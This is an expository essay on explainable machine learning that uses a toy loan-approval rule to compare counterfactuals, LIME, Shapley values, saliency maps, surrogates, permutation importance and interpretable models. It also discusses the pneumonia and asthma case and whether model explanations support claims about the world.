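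Keane and Smyth suggest taking counterfactuals from real past cases, so that each one describes a possible person. In 20 standard datasets, they paired cases that had different outcomes and counted how many features differed. In nearly every dataset, fewer than 1% of the pairs differed in only one or two features. In a German credit dataset with 20 features, 99.9% of the pairs differed in five or more. The count included even tiny numerical differences, but allowing a tolerance of 1% didn't produce many more close pairs. These figures probably overstate the shortage of close pairs somewhat, because they are percentages of all pairs, and a refused applicant needs only one close neighbour who got the loan.

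Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual, which is a clear advantage over an attribution. The program ran the lender's rule on K's application without the missed payments, and the result was an approval. The explanation is true of the model, but it covers only that one change with everything else held fixed. If K clears the missed payments but loses their job in the meantime, the lender will refuse again, and K could not have learned from the counterfactual that income mattered.

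### Similar cases and training examples

A loan officer might instead tell K about a previous applicant with the same answers whom the lender also refused. People find this kind of explanation natural, but it gives K very little information about the model. Of the 256 possible rules for three yes/no features, 128 refuse K, and all 128 also refuse anyone else with K's answers, so the precedent doesn't rule out any of them. It shows only that the lender treated two identical applications the same way, as any fixed rule would.

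A precedent that differs from K in one answer is more useful. If the lender refused someone who was like K except for having no steady income, then K's steady income made no difference. If it approved someone who was like K except for a long residence, then the residence did make the difference, and that person is a real counterfactual for K. Either precedent rules out half of the 128 rules, but neither shows that the model used the earlier case. A neural network doesn't look up earlier cases when it scores K, and a program that finds a similar case afterwards chooses it by its own measure of similarity.

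Some models do work from precedents. A nearest-neighbour model finds the past cases most similar to the new one and goes with the majority. *Wrapper Boxes*, by Su, Li and Lease, applies this idea to neural networks. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, but its final step is replaced with a simple model, such as nearest neighbours or a decision tree, that works on those numbers. The developer can then show exactly which training examples produced each decision. Su and colleagues tested this on detecting toxic speech and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They found a statistically significant difference in performance from the original network in 12% to 27% of comparisons, depending on the dataset, and some of those differences favoured the simple model.

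These explanations are faithful to the simple model, but Su and colleagues are clear that its decisions can differ from the network's. They are complete only if the developer shows every example the model used. If a decision rests on thousands of examples, showing them all will overwhelm the reader, but showing only five makes the explanation less faithful. A limitation that seems more serious is that the network supplies the numbers that determine which texts count as similar, so a reader can see the neighbours without knowing why they are neighbours.

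Training-data attribution means identifying the past examples that made the model decide as it did. Suppose a lender decides by majority vote among the five past borrowers most like K, and three of them defaulted. If one of those three is removed from the records and the next most similar borrower repaid, the vote becomes three to two in K's favour. If the removed borrower's default was a clerical error, K has grounds for contesting the refusal. Su and colleagues tested their method for finding examples whose removal changes a decision, and report that it succeeded more often than an earlier method designed for linear models.

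For an ordinary neural network, finding the exact effect of each training example would require retraining the network without it. Influence functions instead estimate the effect from the mathematics of the loss, but Su and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computation. A lender also can't usually show K other customers' files as an explanation.

### What an attribution cannot guarantee

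Many people read an attribution as a prediction about what would happen if a feature changed a little. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; journal version 2024) examines that reading. Its main theorem assumes that the attribution method is complete, in the sense above, and linear, meaning that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of each model's attributions. Shapley values meet both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up how quickly the output changes along a path from a reference input to the actual one. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily satisfy.

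Under these assumptions, using the attributions to infer how the model behaves near the input may be no better than guessing. Someone who randomly answers "yes" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 30%, which add up to 100%. The theorem shows that no rule for interpreting the attributions can guarantee a higher total.

Suppose, for example, that a lender computes a score from income alone, K's score is 0.4, and the average score is 0.5. Any complete method must attribute the whole gap of −0.1 to K's income, because income is the only feature. But a flexible model could give the same score for K and the same average whether the score rises or falls with income near K's level. The attribution is −0.1 in both cases, so K can't use it to work out whether earning slightly more would help.

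Sarpong and Commey say the theorem shows that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, so methods are bound to disagree. Bilodeau and colleagues prove something narrower. Their theorem doesn't cover LIME, because LIME's coefficients don't have to add up to any particular value. The result also concerns the worst case. For any given reading of the attributions, the class contains some models for which it is wrong. A particular bank's model may not be one of them, but the bank can't find this out from the attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For K, that means entering a slightly higher income and looking at the score.

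### How much the methods disagree

The toy lender already produces a fair amount of disagreement.

| Method | Steady income | Missed payments | Recent move |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, each change cuts the weight to 1/4 | +0.36 | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| LIME, each change cuts the weight to 1/2 | +0.56 | −0.44 | −0.44 |
| Shapley, all applicants equally common | +0.21 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| Shapley, everyone has a steady income | 0 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

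Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often explanations of the same prediction disagree for real models. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 had often seen such disagreement. Nearly all of them thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, because LIME and Shapley values are on different scales, but they expected the methods to agree on which features mattered most, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

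Krishna and colleagues then ran LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on gradients (how fast the output changes as each input value changes) on four datasets. On a neural network trained on seven features of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On a network that sorts news articles by topic, they compared the 11 words each method ranked as most important, and most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than a tenth of the time. Random noise probably isn't the main cause of these disagreements, because they used enough samples for the results to stabilize.

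On images, agreement between methods varied widely. LIME and KernelSHAP, which both work with patches of a picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Two of the gradient methods, which work with single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they settle such disagreements, 86% of the responses either described a personal rule of thumb, such as using a favourite method, or indicated that the practitioner didn't know.

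Sarpong and Commey come closest to a defence. Each method depends on choices about the reference, what it means for a feature to be absent, or which inputs count as close. Methods based on different choices compute different quantities, so asking which method is correct is usually a badly posed question. They propose a checklist of ten items for papers to report with their attributions. The table above partly supports them, since each row is a correct answer to some question. But K asked only one question, and the loan officer can't tell from a checklist which row answers it.

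Their defence also doesn't cover a method that gives different explanations for the same decision each time it is run. Ribeiro and colleagues expected LIME to be fairly robust to the randomness in its sampling. Patel tested this on a model that predicts whether people in a 1994 US census extract earned more than $50,000. He explained the model's predictions for the same 120 people several times without changing anything, and found LIME between 2.5 and 4.6 times less consistent than KernelSHAP.

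Patel used the repeats to measure noise, so that he could tell when an attribution had really changed. He replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band before the model received it. In the coarsest version, everyone from 44 to 90 became 67. KernelSHAP's attribution for age changed by more than its noise under all six sets of bands he tried, while LIME's did so under only two. Depending on the bands, 45% to 94% of people had a large change in KernelSHAP's attribution but kept the same predicted class.

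This is less serious than it sounds. Patel proves that for KernelSHAP, the banding amounts to explaining the same model for a person of a different age, and a model may well treat a 67-year-old differently from a 45-year-old. The order of the features also hardly changed, and the top three typically stayed the same. The banding would therefore be a problem for a bank that quotes the numbers to applicants, but of little concern to one that tells them only which factors mattered most. These findings come from one dataset, one model and one feature.

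### Different models, different explanations

Attributions also change when developers train a model again. *Signal or noise?* compared networks that read electrocardiograms and differed only in the random numbers that started their training. All of them predicted well, but their maps of which parts of the heartbeat mattered had an average correlation of 0.52 between networks. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that Shapley attributions can differ between models of different types even when their predictions agree.

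*Signal or noise?* appeals to the principle that models which compute the same function should get the same attributions, but models that do equally well on a test needn't compute the same function. Suppose everyone in the lender's test data has a steady income. The rule "B or C" then makes exactly the same predictions on that data as the lender's own rule. If the reference group includes all kinds of applicant, steady income gets +5/24 in K's case under the lender's rule and 0 under "B or C". Both attributions are right, because the lender's rule uses income and "B or C" doesn't. The heart study still shows that a doctor shouldn't take one network's map as a discovery about hearts.

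In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) make the related argument that ranking two features that carry much the same information, such as missed payments and the phone contract, amounts to a coin toss. The three independent researchers had a computer check 305 of their theorems. Such a check shows that the conclusions follow from the definitions, but it can't show that the definitions capture what people want from a ranking.

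*Explainable AI needs formalization* raises a similar problem. Shapley values, LIME and counterfactuals can all assign importance to a feature that has no statistical connection with the outcome. Suppose a lender knows an applicant's income for the current month, and incomes in the area rise every summer. The month is unrelated to who defaults, but a good model will use it to correct the income figure, so an attribution method will give the month some weight. This describes the model accurately and misleads only if someone concludes that people who apply in July are worse risks.

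### Checking explanations against the model

More worryingly, an explanation may hardly depend on the model at all. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, describe a test of saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the output. The experimenters made maps for trained networks and for untrained ones with the same architecture and random weights. For most kinds of map, the two sets were strikingly similar, even though an untrained network can't recognise anything. Those maps therefore can't mainly have shown what the trained networks had learned.

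Schuster and Boge report other failures of this sort. Adding the same constant to every input made several kinds of map highlight the wrong things, even though the network's prediction stayed the same. Rudin found a picture whose maps for two completely different predictions looked nearly the same.

Another approach is to remove the features that an explanation ranks highest, retrain the model, and measure how much worse it gets. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall further than after removing features at random. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), many popular methods did no better than random on a benchmark built on this idea. The test is demanding, but it may be slightly unfair, because a retrained model can switch to another feature that carries the same information. Accuracy then holds up even though the explanation of the original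 model was right.

The same paper cites a comparison of seven kinds of saliency map with radiologists reading chest X-rays, in which every kind of map did significantly worse than the radiologists at locating disease. This shows that doctors shouldn't use such maps to find disease, but it is weaker evidence that the maps misrepresent the network's reasoning. If a network bases its diagnosis on something in the corner of the X-ray, a faithful map will highlight the corner, and the comparison will count that as an error.

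### Criteria for robust explanations

In most real cases, nobody has the right explanation to compare against. Schuster and Boge propose to look for consistency instead, as scientists do when they measure the same thing with different instruments. They set out two criteria. *Explanation method robustness* applies to one method at a time. Let $z_i$ and $z_j$ be two inputs with their outputs, and let $X(z)$ be the method's explanation of $z$. The method must give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones:

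$$d'(z_i, z_j) < \varepsilon \Rightarrow d(X(z_i), X(z_j)) < \delta, \qquad d'(z_i, z_j) > \varepsilon' \Rightarrow d(X(z_i), X(z_j)) > \delta'$$

where $d'$ measures the distance between cases and $d$ the distance between explanations. The same must hold for whole models, which is the part that saliency maps fail when they look alike for trained and untrained networks.

*Explanatory robustness* then compares several methods with the same goal. The methods must agree about the same decision and must stop agreeing when the decisions or models differ. Schuster and Boge want each method to pass individually before being compared with others, because several bad methods might agree by accident.

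The criteria are hard to apply. An applicant who differs from K only in having a long residence gets the opposite decision. Whether the two count as similar depends on how much weight the outcome has in $d'$, and Schuster and Boge leave that weight and all the tolerances to the context. Cases that are far apart can also deserve the same explanation. The lender refuses everyone without a steady income, whatever their other answers, so "no steady income" is a sufficient reason for all of these refusals. Schuster and Boge allow for this with a looser version, in which different cases can get the same explanation, but only rarely.

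Most of the dispute is over whether LIME and Shapley values have "the same goal". Schuster and Boge treat them as two ways to get the same result, so on their view disagreement between the methods is a reason for distrust. Sarpong and Commey hold that the methods compute different things. Their view seems closer to the truth in K's case, since the narrow LIME and the first Shapley calculation both describe the lender correctly but give different numbers. The methods do agree that missed payments and the recent move hurt K, and that the two mattered equally. Agreement on signs and ranks is probably the most one can reasonably ask for.

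Schuster and Boge acknowledge that consistent explanations can be consistently wrong, and that nobody has yet measured how well passing their criteria predicts a correct explanation. Model owners can also use such explanations to mislead an auditor.

An example from Ribeiro and colleagues may be the best case for using these methods anyway. They trained a classifier to tell posts in a newsgroup about Christianity from posts in one about atheism, and its held-out accuracy was 94%. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The test set came from the same newsgroups and had the same quirk, so the accuracy score couldn't reveal it.

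Most of the objections don't affect this use of LIME. The explanation gave the developers a word to suspect, and they could confirm their suspicion by deleting it and running the classifier again. They could do this even if the weight on "Posting" wasn't exactly right, or if Shapley values would have ranked the word second. The problem was also easier to spot because anyone can see that "Posting" is irrelevant to religion. A lender's developers would find it harder to judge a weight of −0.29 on a recent move, because people who have just moved may really default more often.

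## Explaining a whole model

A developer who finds the word "Posting" in one explanation needs a system-level explanation to learn how much the classifier depends on that word in general. One way to get this is to build a model that people can read in the first place. If the model is already opaque, developers can train a simple model to imitate it and read that instead, or run the opaque model many times and summarise what it does.

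### Models built to be read

A scorecard is a linear model written as points. The toy lender's rule can be written as a scorecard that gives 2 points for a steady income, 1 for no missed payments and 1 for a long residence, and approves anyone with at least 3. The card shows how the lender treats everybody, and also that K, with 2 points, was one point short of approval.

A rule list arranges the same rule as a series of tests:

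1. If there is no steady income, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if there are no missed payments, approve.
3. Otherwise, if the residence is long, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

The order of the lines matters. Someone who read only line 3 might think that a long residence is enough for a loan, but the line applies only to people who match neither of the first two. In a long list, the reader has to keep all the earlier lines in mind. A line on a scorecard means the same thing for everyone, but some rules can't be written as a scorecard. For example, a lender might want to approve only people who have exactly one of B and C. Each would have to earn enough points alone to reach the cut-off, so someone with both would score even higher and also be approved.

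A generalized additive model, or GAM, extends the scorecard to features such as age, where the points can follow a curve. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted GAMs to hospital records, including one that predicts whether a patient with pneumonia will die. If $p$ is the probability of death, the model has the form

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

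The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which allows the contributions to be added. $\beta_0$ is a baseline, and each $f_j$ is a curve for one feature. A plain GAM has only these terms. A GA2M also includes the last sum, which has a term for each selected pair of features. Readers can view these pair terms as heat maps.

About one patient in ten died, which corresponds to a baseline of −2.2. The age curve is flat at about −0.27 up to the age of 50, crosses zero at 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. An 86-year-old whose other features all contribute zero therefore has a total of −1.85, or a 13.6% risk of death. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1, which raises the risk to about 30% or more. Adding 1 always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but it takes a 10% risk to 23% and a 50% risk to 73%, so the curves can't be read as percentages.

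The curves can also reveal oddities in the data. The heart rate curve was flat from 40 to 120, and when Caruana and colleagues investigated, they found no patients with a recorded rate in that range. Apparently the hospitals had counted such rates as normal and entered them as 0. The heat map for age and cancer shows that risk rises with age among patients without cancer but is highest for the youngest among those with cancer. Two separate curves wouldn't show this difference.

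An expert could review this model's 56 terms in an afternoon. A second model, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, has over 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues explained it using its predictions for three patients. One patient had a predicted risk of 93%. The largest contributions came from four counts of hospital stays: 40 in total, 19 in the last year, 10 in the last six months and 4 in the last three months. The contributions add up exactly to the model's score, but the four counts overlap heavily, so how the model divides the risk among them is partly arbitrary. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that adding or removing a correlated feature and retraining would change the other features' curves.

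A model with 4,000 terms, like the earlier tree with 4,096 leaves, is too large to understand as a whole. For smaller problems, Molnar, König and colleagues recommend starting with a linear model or a decision tree, then trying a GAM, and choosing something more complex only if the gain in performance matters (*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, 2020). Rudin goes further and wants readable models to replace explained black boxes in all high-stakes decisions. Researchers disagree about how much this would reduce accuracy.

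### Imitating an opaque model

If the opaque model is already in use, a developer can train a surrogate, a simple model that imitates it. The developer runs the opaque model on many inputs, records its outputs, and trains a small tree, rule list or weighted sum to predict those outputs instead of the real outcomes. The surrogate's *fidelity* is how closely it matches the opaque model.

Suppose the toy lender's rule were secret, and a developer approximated it with a surrogate that could use only one fact about each applicant. The best surrogate would be "approve anyone with a steady income", which agrees with the lender on seven of the eight kinds of applicant, all except K's. Its fidelity is 87.5% if all kinds are equally common.

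The lender is a fixed rule with no noise, so the missing 12.5% consists entirely of things the lender does that the surrogate leaves out. In many other statistical problems, the part that a simple model fails to explain is at least partly noise. If only 2% of applicants were like K, fidelity would be 98%, but the explanation would still be wrong for everyone in that 2%. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a surrogate for a whole model can smooth away such differences, and recommends flagging the regions where the surrogate is unreliable.

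The fidelity score also depends on how the developer measures it. For numerical outputs, a common choice is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - g(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - \bar{f}\big)^2}$$

where $f$ is the opaque model, $\bar{f}$ its average output and $g$ the surrogate. A value of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than always giving the average. The weighted sum that best fits the toy lender starts at −0.25 and adds 0.75 for a steady income and 0.25 for each of the other two. Its $R^2$ is 0.73, which sounds mediocre. But if the developer counts any score above 0.6 as an approval, the sum agrees with the lender about all eight kinds of applicant. *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines fidelity as an average loss, so there a lower number is better.

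The developer usually calculates fidelity on a sample, whichever measure is used. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts this empirical fidelity with a requirement that the surrogate and the original agree on every input in the domain. A surrogate that met the stricter requirement could replace the original. The same survey describes hybrid models, which send some cases to a readable component and the rest to an opaque one. A hybrid version of the toy lender might use a readable rule to refuse everyone without a steady income and leave the other applicants to a neural network. Half the applicants would then have a full explanation, and K would at least know that the network had made the decision.

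A surrogate can match a model on every case in a sample and still rely on different information. In the earlier example, the applicants with phone contracts were exactly those with no missed payments. A surrogate could therefore use the phone contract instead of the missed payments, match every decision in the lender's files, and lead K to think that a phone contract would help. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which is about language models, therefore treats matching outputs as the weakest of several tests. A stricter test is to remove parts of the input and check whether both models respond in the same way. If the developer clears the missed payments from K's file, the lender's model approves K but this surrogate doesn't.

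People sometimes also use a surrogate to learn why the original model predicts so well, but this can fail. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found that surrogates with high fidelity to a neural network often missed the gains that made the network better than simpler models, and several predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. If a network is right about 90% of applicants and a surrogate agrees with it about 95%, the surrogate may be right about only 85%, which is worse than a simple model with 86% accuracy. The 5% of applicants on whom the network and surrogate disagree could account for the network's entire advantage over the simple model.

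### Permutation importance

Instead of imitating the model, a developer can measure how much it depends on each feature. Permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, takes a dataset with known outcomes, shuffles one column so that each person gets somebody else's value, and records how much worse the predictions become. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the formula as a sum, which becomes an average when divided by the number of cases $N$:

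$$VI_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big) \Big]$$

Here $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is case $i$ with a shuffled value for feature $j$, and $L$ is the loss.

Suppose the toy lender is always right about who will default, and that half the applicants answer "yes" to each question, independently of their other answers. Shuffling the income answers changes them for half the applicants. This affects the decision only for the three-quarters who answer "yes" on payment record or residence, so the error rate rises from 0 to 37.5%. Shuffling the payment records also changes half the answers, but this affects only the quarter of applicants with a steady income and a recent move, so the error rate rises to 12.5%. The figure for residence is also 12.5%, and together the three figures summarize the rule fairly.

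Now add the phone contract, which always goes with a clean payment record. The following four models make identical decisions about every applicant who exists, but shuffling gives different results:

| How the model treats phone contracts | Importance of missed payments | Importance of phone contract |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 12.5 | 0 |
| Uses them in place of the payment record | 0 | 12.5 |
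| Counts a clean record only with a contract | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Refuses anyone whose two answers conflict | 18.75 | 18.75 |

The figures are percentage points of added error. They differ because shuffling creates applicants with both a phone contract and missed payments, or with neither. No such people exist, so nothing in training determined how the model should treat them. In the last row, both features appear more important than residence, which still scores 12.5. Yet a model could ignore the phone contract and get every case right.

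Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy, where shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men. They also measured the effect in a simulation where they knew the correct ranking of the features. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, and five of the features had a weight of 1. When all ten were independent, random forests (averages of many decision trees), neural networks and linear models all ranked them correctly. When two of the five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, the random forests and neural networks ranked those two above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. The linear models still ranked the features correctly, so the error required both correlated features and a flexible model.

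Hooker and Mentch suggest removing the feature and retraining the model, or shuffling the feature only among similar people (conditional shuffling). But if either the payment record or the phone contract is removed, the retrained model can use the other, so both get an importance of 0, even though removing both would make the predictions worse. Shuffling payment records only among people with the same phone contract changes nothing, so it also gives 0. Both methods correctly measure whether a feature adds anything to the others, but that was not the original question. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) notes that conditional shuffling changes the meaning of the measure and in the worst case can break it.

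Ordinary shuffling seems better for finding out what the model itself responds to, just as the marginal definition did for Shapley values. In the first two rows of the table, it correctly shows which of the two features the model uses. But permutation importance is based on loss, so it misses features that a model uses without improving its predictions. Molnar and colleagues trained a model on 20 random features to predict a random target. On test data, shuffling gave none of the features any importance, because none improved the predictions, but average Shapley values showed that the model was using them.

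### Partial dependence

An importance score shows how much a feature matters but not in which direction. A partial dependence plot shows the direction. To draw one, a developer sets a feature to the same value for everybody, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values:

$$PD_j(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f\big(x_i^{v,j}\big)$$

where $x_i^{v,j}$ is case $i$ with feature $j$ set to $v$. If every applicant had a steady income, the toy lender would approve 75%, and if nobody did, it would approve none. For a clean payment record, the figures are 50% and 25%.

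Correlated features cause the same problem here. The model in the last row of the table refuses anyone whose answers conflict. Giving everyone a clean record creates a conflict for the half without phone contracts, and the plot shows an approval rate of 25%. Giving everyone missed payments lowers it to 12.5%. The model actually approves 37.5% of applicants, including half of those with clean records. Both points on the plot are below this average, which would be impossible if the plot described real applicants.

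Averages also hide differences between people. Clearing the payment record raises the toy lender's approval rate by 25 percentage points because a quarter of applicants, including K, would be approved with a clear record and refused without one. The record makes no difference to the rest. An individual conditional expectation plot shows this by drawing a separate line for each applicant. The average of these lines is the partial dependence plot.

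### Choosing representative explanations

Developers can also look at explanations of single decisions and choose them so that together they give a picture of the model. SP-LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues proposed along with LIME, does this as follows:

1. Run LIME on many inputs and put the results in a table, with one row for each input and one column for each feature.
2. Give each feature an importance equal to the square root of the sum of its weights, ignoring their signs.
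3. Choose the input whose explanation covers the most importance.
4. Keep adding the input that covers the most importance not yet covered, until there are as many explanations as somebody is willing to read.

If ten explanations give the word "Posting" a weight of 1 and one gives "church" a weight of 1, the importance of "Posting" is about 3.2 and that of "church" is 1. Once the program has picked an explanation containing "Posting", a second one adds no coverage for that word, so the program favors explanations with words not yet covered. Finding the best possible set is NP-hard, but this step-by-step search always achieves at least 63% of the best coverage.

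Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on people with no expertise in machine learning. The participants chose between the newsgroup classifier that had learned to use "Posting", which scored 94.0% on test posts, and one trained on a cleaned version of the data, which scored 88.6%. The second classifier did better on new web pages about religion, with 69.0% against 57.3%, so going by test accuracy would have led to the wrong choice. Most participants picked the second classifier after seeing explanations for a handful of posts, and they did better when SP-LIME chose the posts than when the posts were picked at random.

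This is good evidence that a few well-chosen explanations can expose a common fault. They are less likely to expose a rare one, because the program gives the most importance to features that appear in many explanations. The program also chooses explanations to cover features rather than kinds of behaviour, so once it has shown one applicant for whom all three of the lender's features matter, adding K would not improve its coverage.

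### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known argument for reading the whole model comes from a mid-1990s study of pneumonia. Researchers on a large project in the United States tried to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. They compared several methods by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On one dataset, neural networks reached 0.86 and logistic regression, which uses a simple weighted sum, reached 0.77.

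One of the less accurate methods produced readable rules, including one that said patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied that treatment to patients who needed it.

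The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed this, for example by removing the asthma feature and retraining, but they worried that they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women might also have received more aggressive care, and the networks might have learned to recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression, even though it was less accurate. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see the weight for asthma and change it.

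Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with data on 14,199 of these patients, of whom 10.86% had died. Each patient had 46 features, from age and blood pressure to findings on a chest X-ray. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (combines many small models) | 0.849 |
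| GAM | 0.854 |
| GA2M | 0.858 |

The best model was also readable, and its asthma term was negative, as in the 1990s. An expert can set that term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project hadn't noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) concluded that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a medical model before hospitals use it, however good its test score.

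The test score can't show whether the correction is an improvement. The asthmatic patients in the test set had also received intensive care, so a model that predicts more deaths among them will probably score slightly worse. The data also don't show how far to raise the curve, so the reader who makes the correction has to rely on medical knowledge.

The philosopher Alex London replied in 2019 that the model had made no mistake. The data recorded who died under normal hospital care, and asthmatic patients did have a lower risk under that care. The model was actuarially correct about who was most likely to die given current treatment, and a hospital could use it to find patients who need more than the usual care. Who would die without treatment is a causal question, and nobody should have expected these data to answer it. London adds that the same applies to every patient, since everyone's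 outcome reflects the care they received. He recommends deciding which judgements a dataset can support, testing the model on exactly those, and using it for nothing else. He also thinks that readable models can make people more likely to treat an association as a cause.

London seems right about what the data could show, and his point casts doubt on the idea that redrawing one curve made the model safe. If treatment affected all the outcomes, the other 55 terms may also be wrong for the admission decision, some in ways that wouldn't look odd to a doctor. But the researchers did want to make that decision, so an answer to a different question was no use to them. The strange rule also alerted them to the mismatch. They could have noticed it earlier by thinking about how hospitals had produced the data, as London recommends, but apparently they hadn't.

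London is less convincing when he says that even a simple model would learn from fuller treatment records how dangerous asthma is without intensive care. It could learn this only from asthmatic patients who didn't receive intensive care. There may have been few such patients, and doctors presumably kept them out of intensive care because they were less ill.

### From the model to the world

Scientists often hope to learn about a subject by studying a model trained on data about it. For example, they train a network on brain scans, find out which features it relies on, and treat the result as a discovery about brains. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that this last step isn't justified, no matter how accurate the model or how faithful the explanation.

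Two checks support the scientist's conclusion. One tests the model's reliability by comparing its outputs with what happened, and the other tests the explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. A claim about causes or mechanisms also requires comparing how the model works with how the world works. Neither check does this, even when the model matches every outcome and the explanation describes the model exactly.

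The scorecard and the rule list from the beginning of this section show why. They make the same decision about all eight kinds of applicant, but the scorecard adds up points and the rule list goes through a series of tests. Suppose they also predict default perfectly, and that borrowers get into trouble in stages. Those without a steady income run out of money regardless, while the rest default only if they were already behind on payments and then had to pay for a move. The rule list happens to follow these stages, but the scorecard's total doesn't correspond to anything in the borrowers' lives.

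One researcher faithfully describes the rule list and concludes that default happens in stages. Another faithfully describes the scorecard and concludes that default happens when some underlying weakness builds up past a limit. The two models are equally reliable, but only the first researcher is right. Oh and Jin say that such a researcher's belief is true by luck, because the same evidence would have supported a false one. Methods such as LIME and Shapley values can't distinguish the two models, because they use only a model's outputs, which are the same for both.

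A more practical case involves chest X-rays. Suppose that patients with a disease always lie in a slightly different position from healthy ones, at every hospital that researchers can test. One model could detect the disease and another the position, and they would make the same predictions. (If the link failed at some hospital, this would be ordinary shortcut learning, and a test there could catch it.) A single sick patient in a healthy patient's position would distinguish the two models, but ordinary data contain no such patient. Researchers would have to position a patient that way or alter an image, and to do that they would already need to know what to vary.

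The argument is strongest for mechanisms. It seems to claim a little too much about what would happen if something changed, which Oh and Jin's definition of structure also includes. A model that gives the right output even for deliberately changed inputs does show what would happen after such a change, whatever goes on inside it. Few models have passed that test. The pneumonia model couldn't have, because even perfect predictions for patients who received normal care would not show who would die without it.

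One reply is to build what scientists already know into the model. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) argues that generic networks don't represent their targets in the scientific sense, but that theory can supply the missing connection by constraining the network's design. Oh and Jin accept that an explanation of such a model could describe the world. But the scientists put that part of the structure there themselves, so they haven't discovered it through the explanation.

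Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, are more optimistic. Philosophers of science have long argued that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories weren't at least approximately true. Rowbottom and colleagues extend this argument to systems such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and argue that such systems may succeed because they accurately represent important aspects of their targets. This is compatible with part of Oh and Jin's argument, because two checks that can't prove a claim may still make it more likely, especially if a model succeeds on very varied cases. The X-ray example shows the weakness of inferring accurate representation from success, since the model's success there has another, ordinary explanation.

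The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2019) that the main limit on what scientists can understand with a model is a lack of evidence for the link between the model and its target, rather than the model's complexity or opacity. On this view, a doctor would need evidence about the disease to tell whether position is part of it, and reading every weight in the X-ray network wouldn't provide that evidence. A scientist who has such evidence may be able to learn something from a model that nobody can read.

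Sullivan's later paper, *Do ML models represent their targets?*, compares these models to the highly simplified "toy models" that scientists can learn from even when the models don't resemble their targets. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024) makes a similar comparison for rule lists and small trees that imitate an opaque model. But the target of such a surrogate is another model, so before drawing any conclusion about the world, its user needs evidence linking the surrogate to the opaque model and the opaque model to the world.

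Sullivan distinguishes explanations of how something could happen from explanations of how it actually happens. A model whose link to the world is still uncertain can provide the first kind. Oh and Jin accept this weaker claim but add that even a possible explanation needs outside support before it is worth taking seriously. Without that support, researchers can't tell a promising feature from an accident of the data. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* describes a case from cosmology where that support exists. Researchers use machine learning alongside simulations that already contain the relevant physics, and the philosopher Helen Meskhidze argues that this is partly why they can gain understanding from it.

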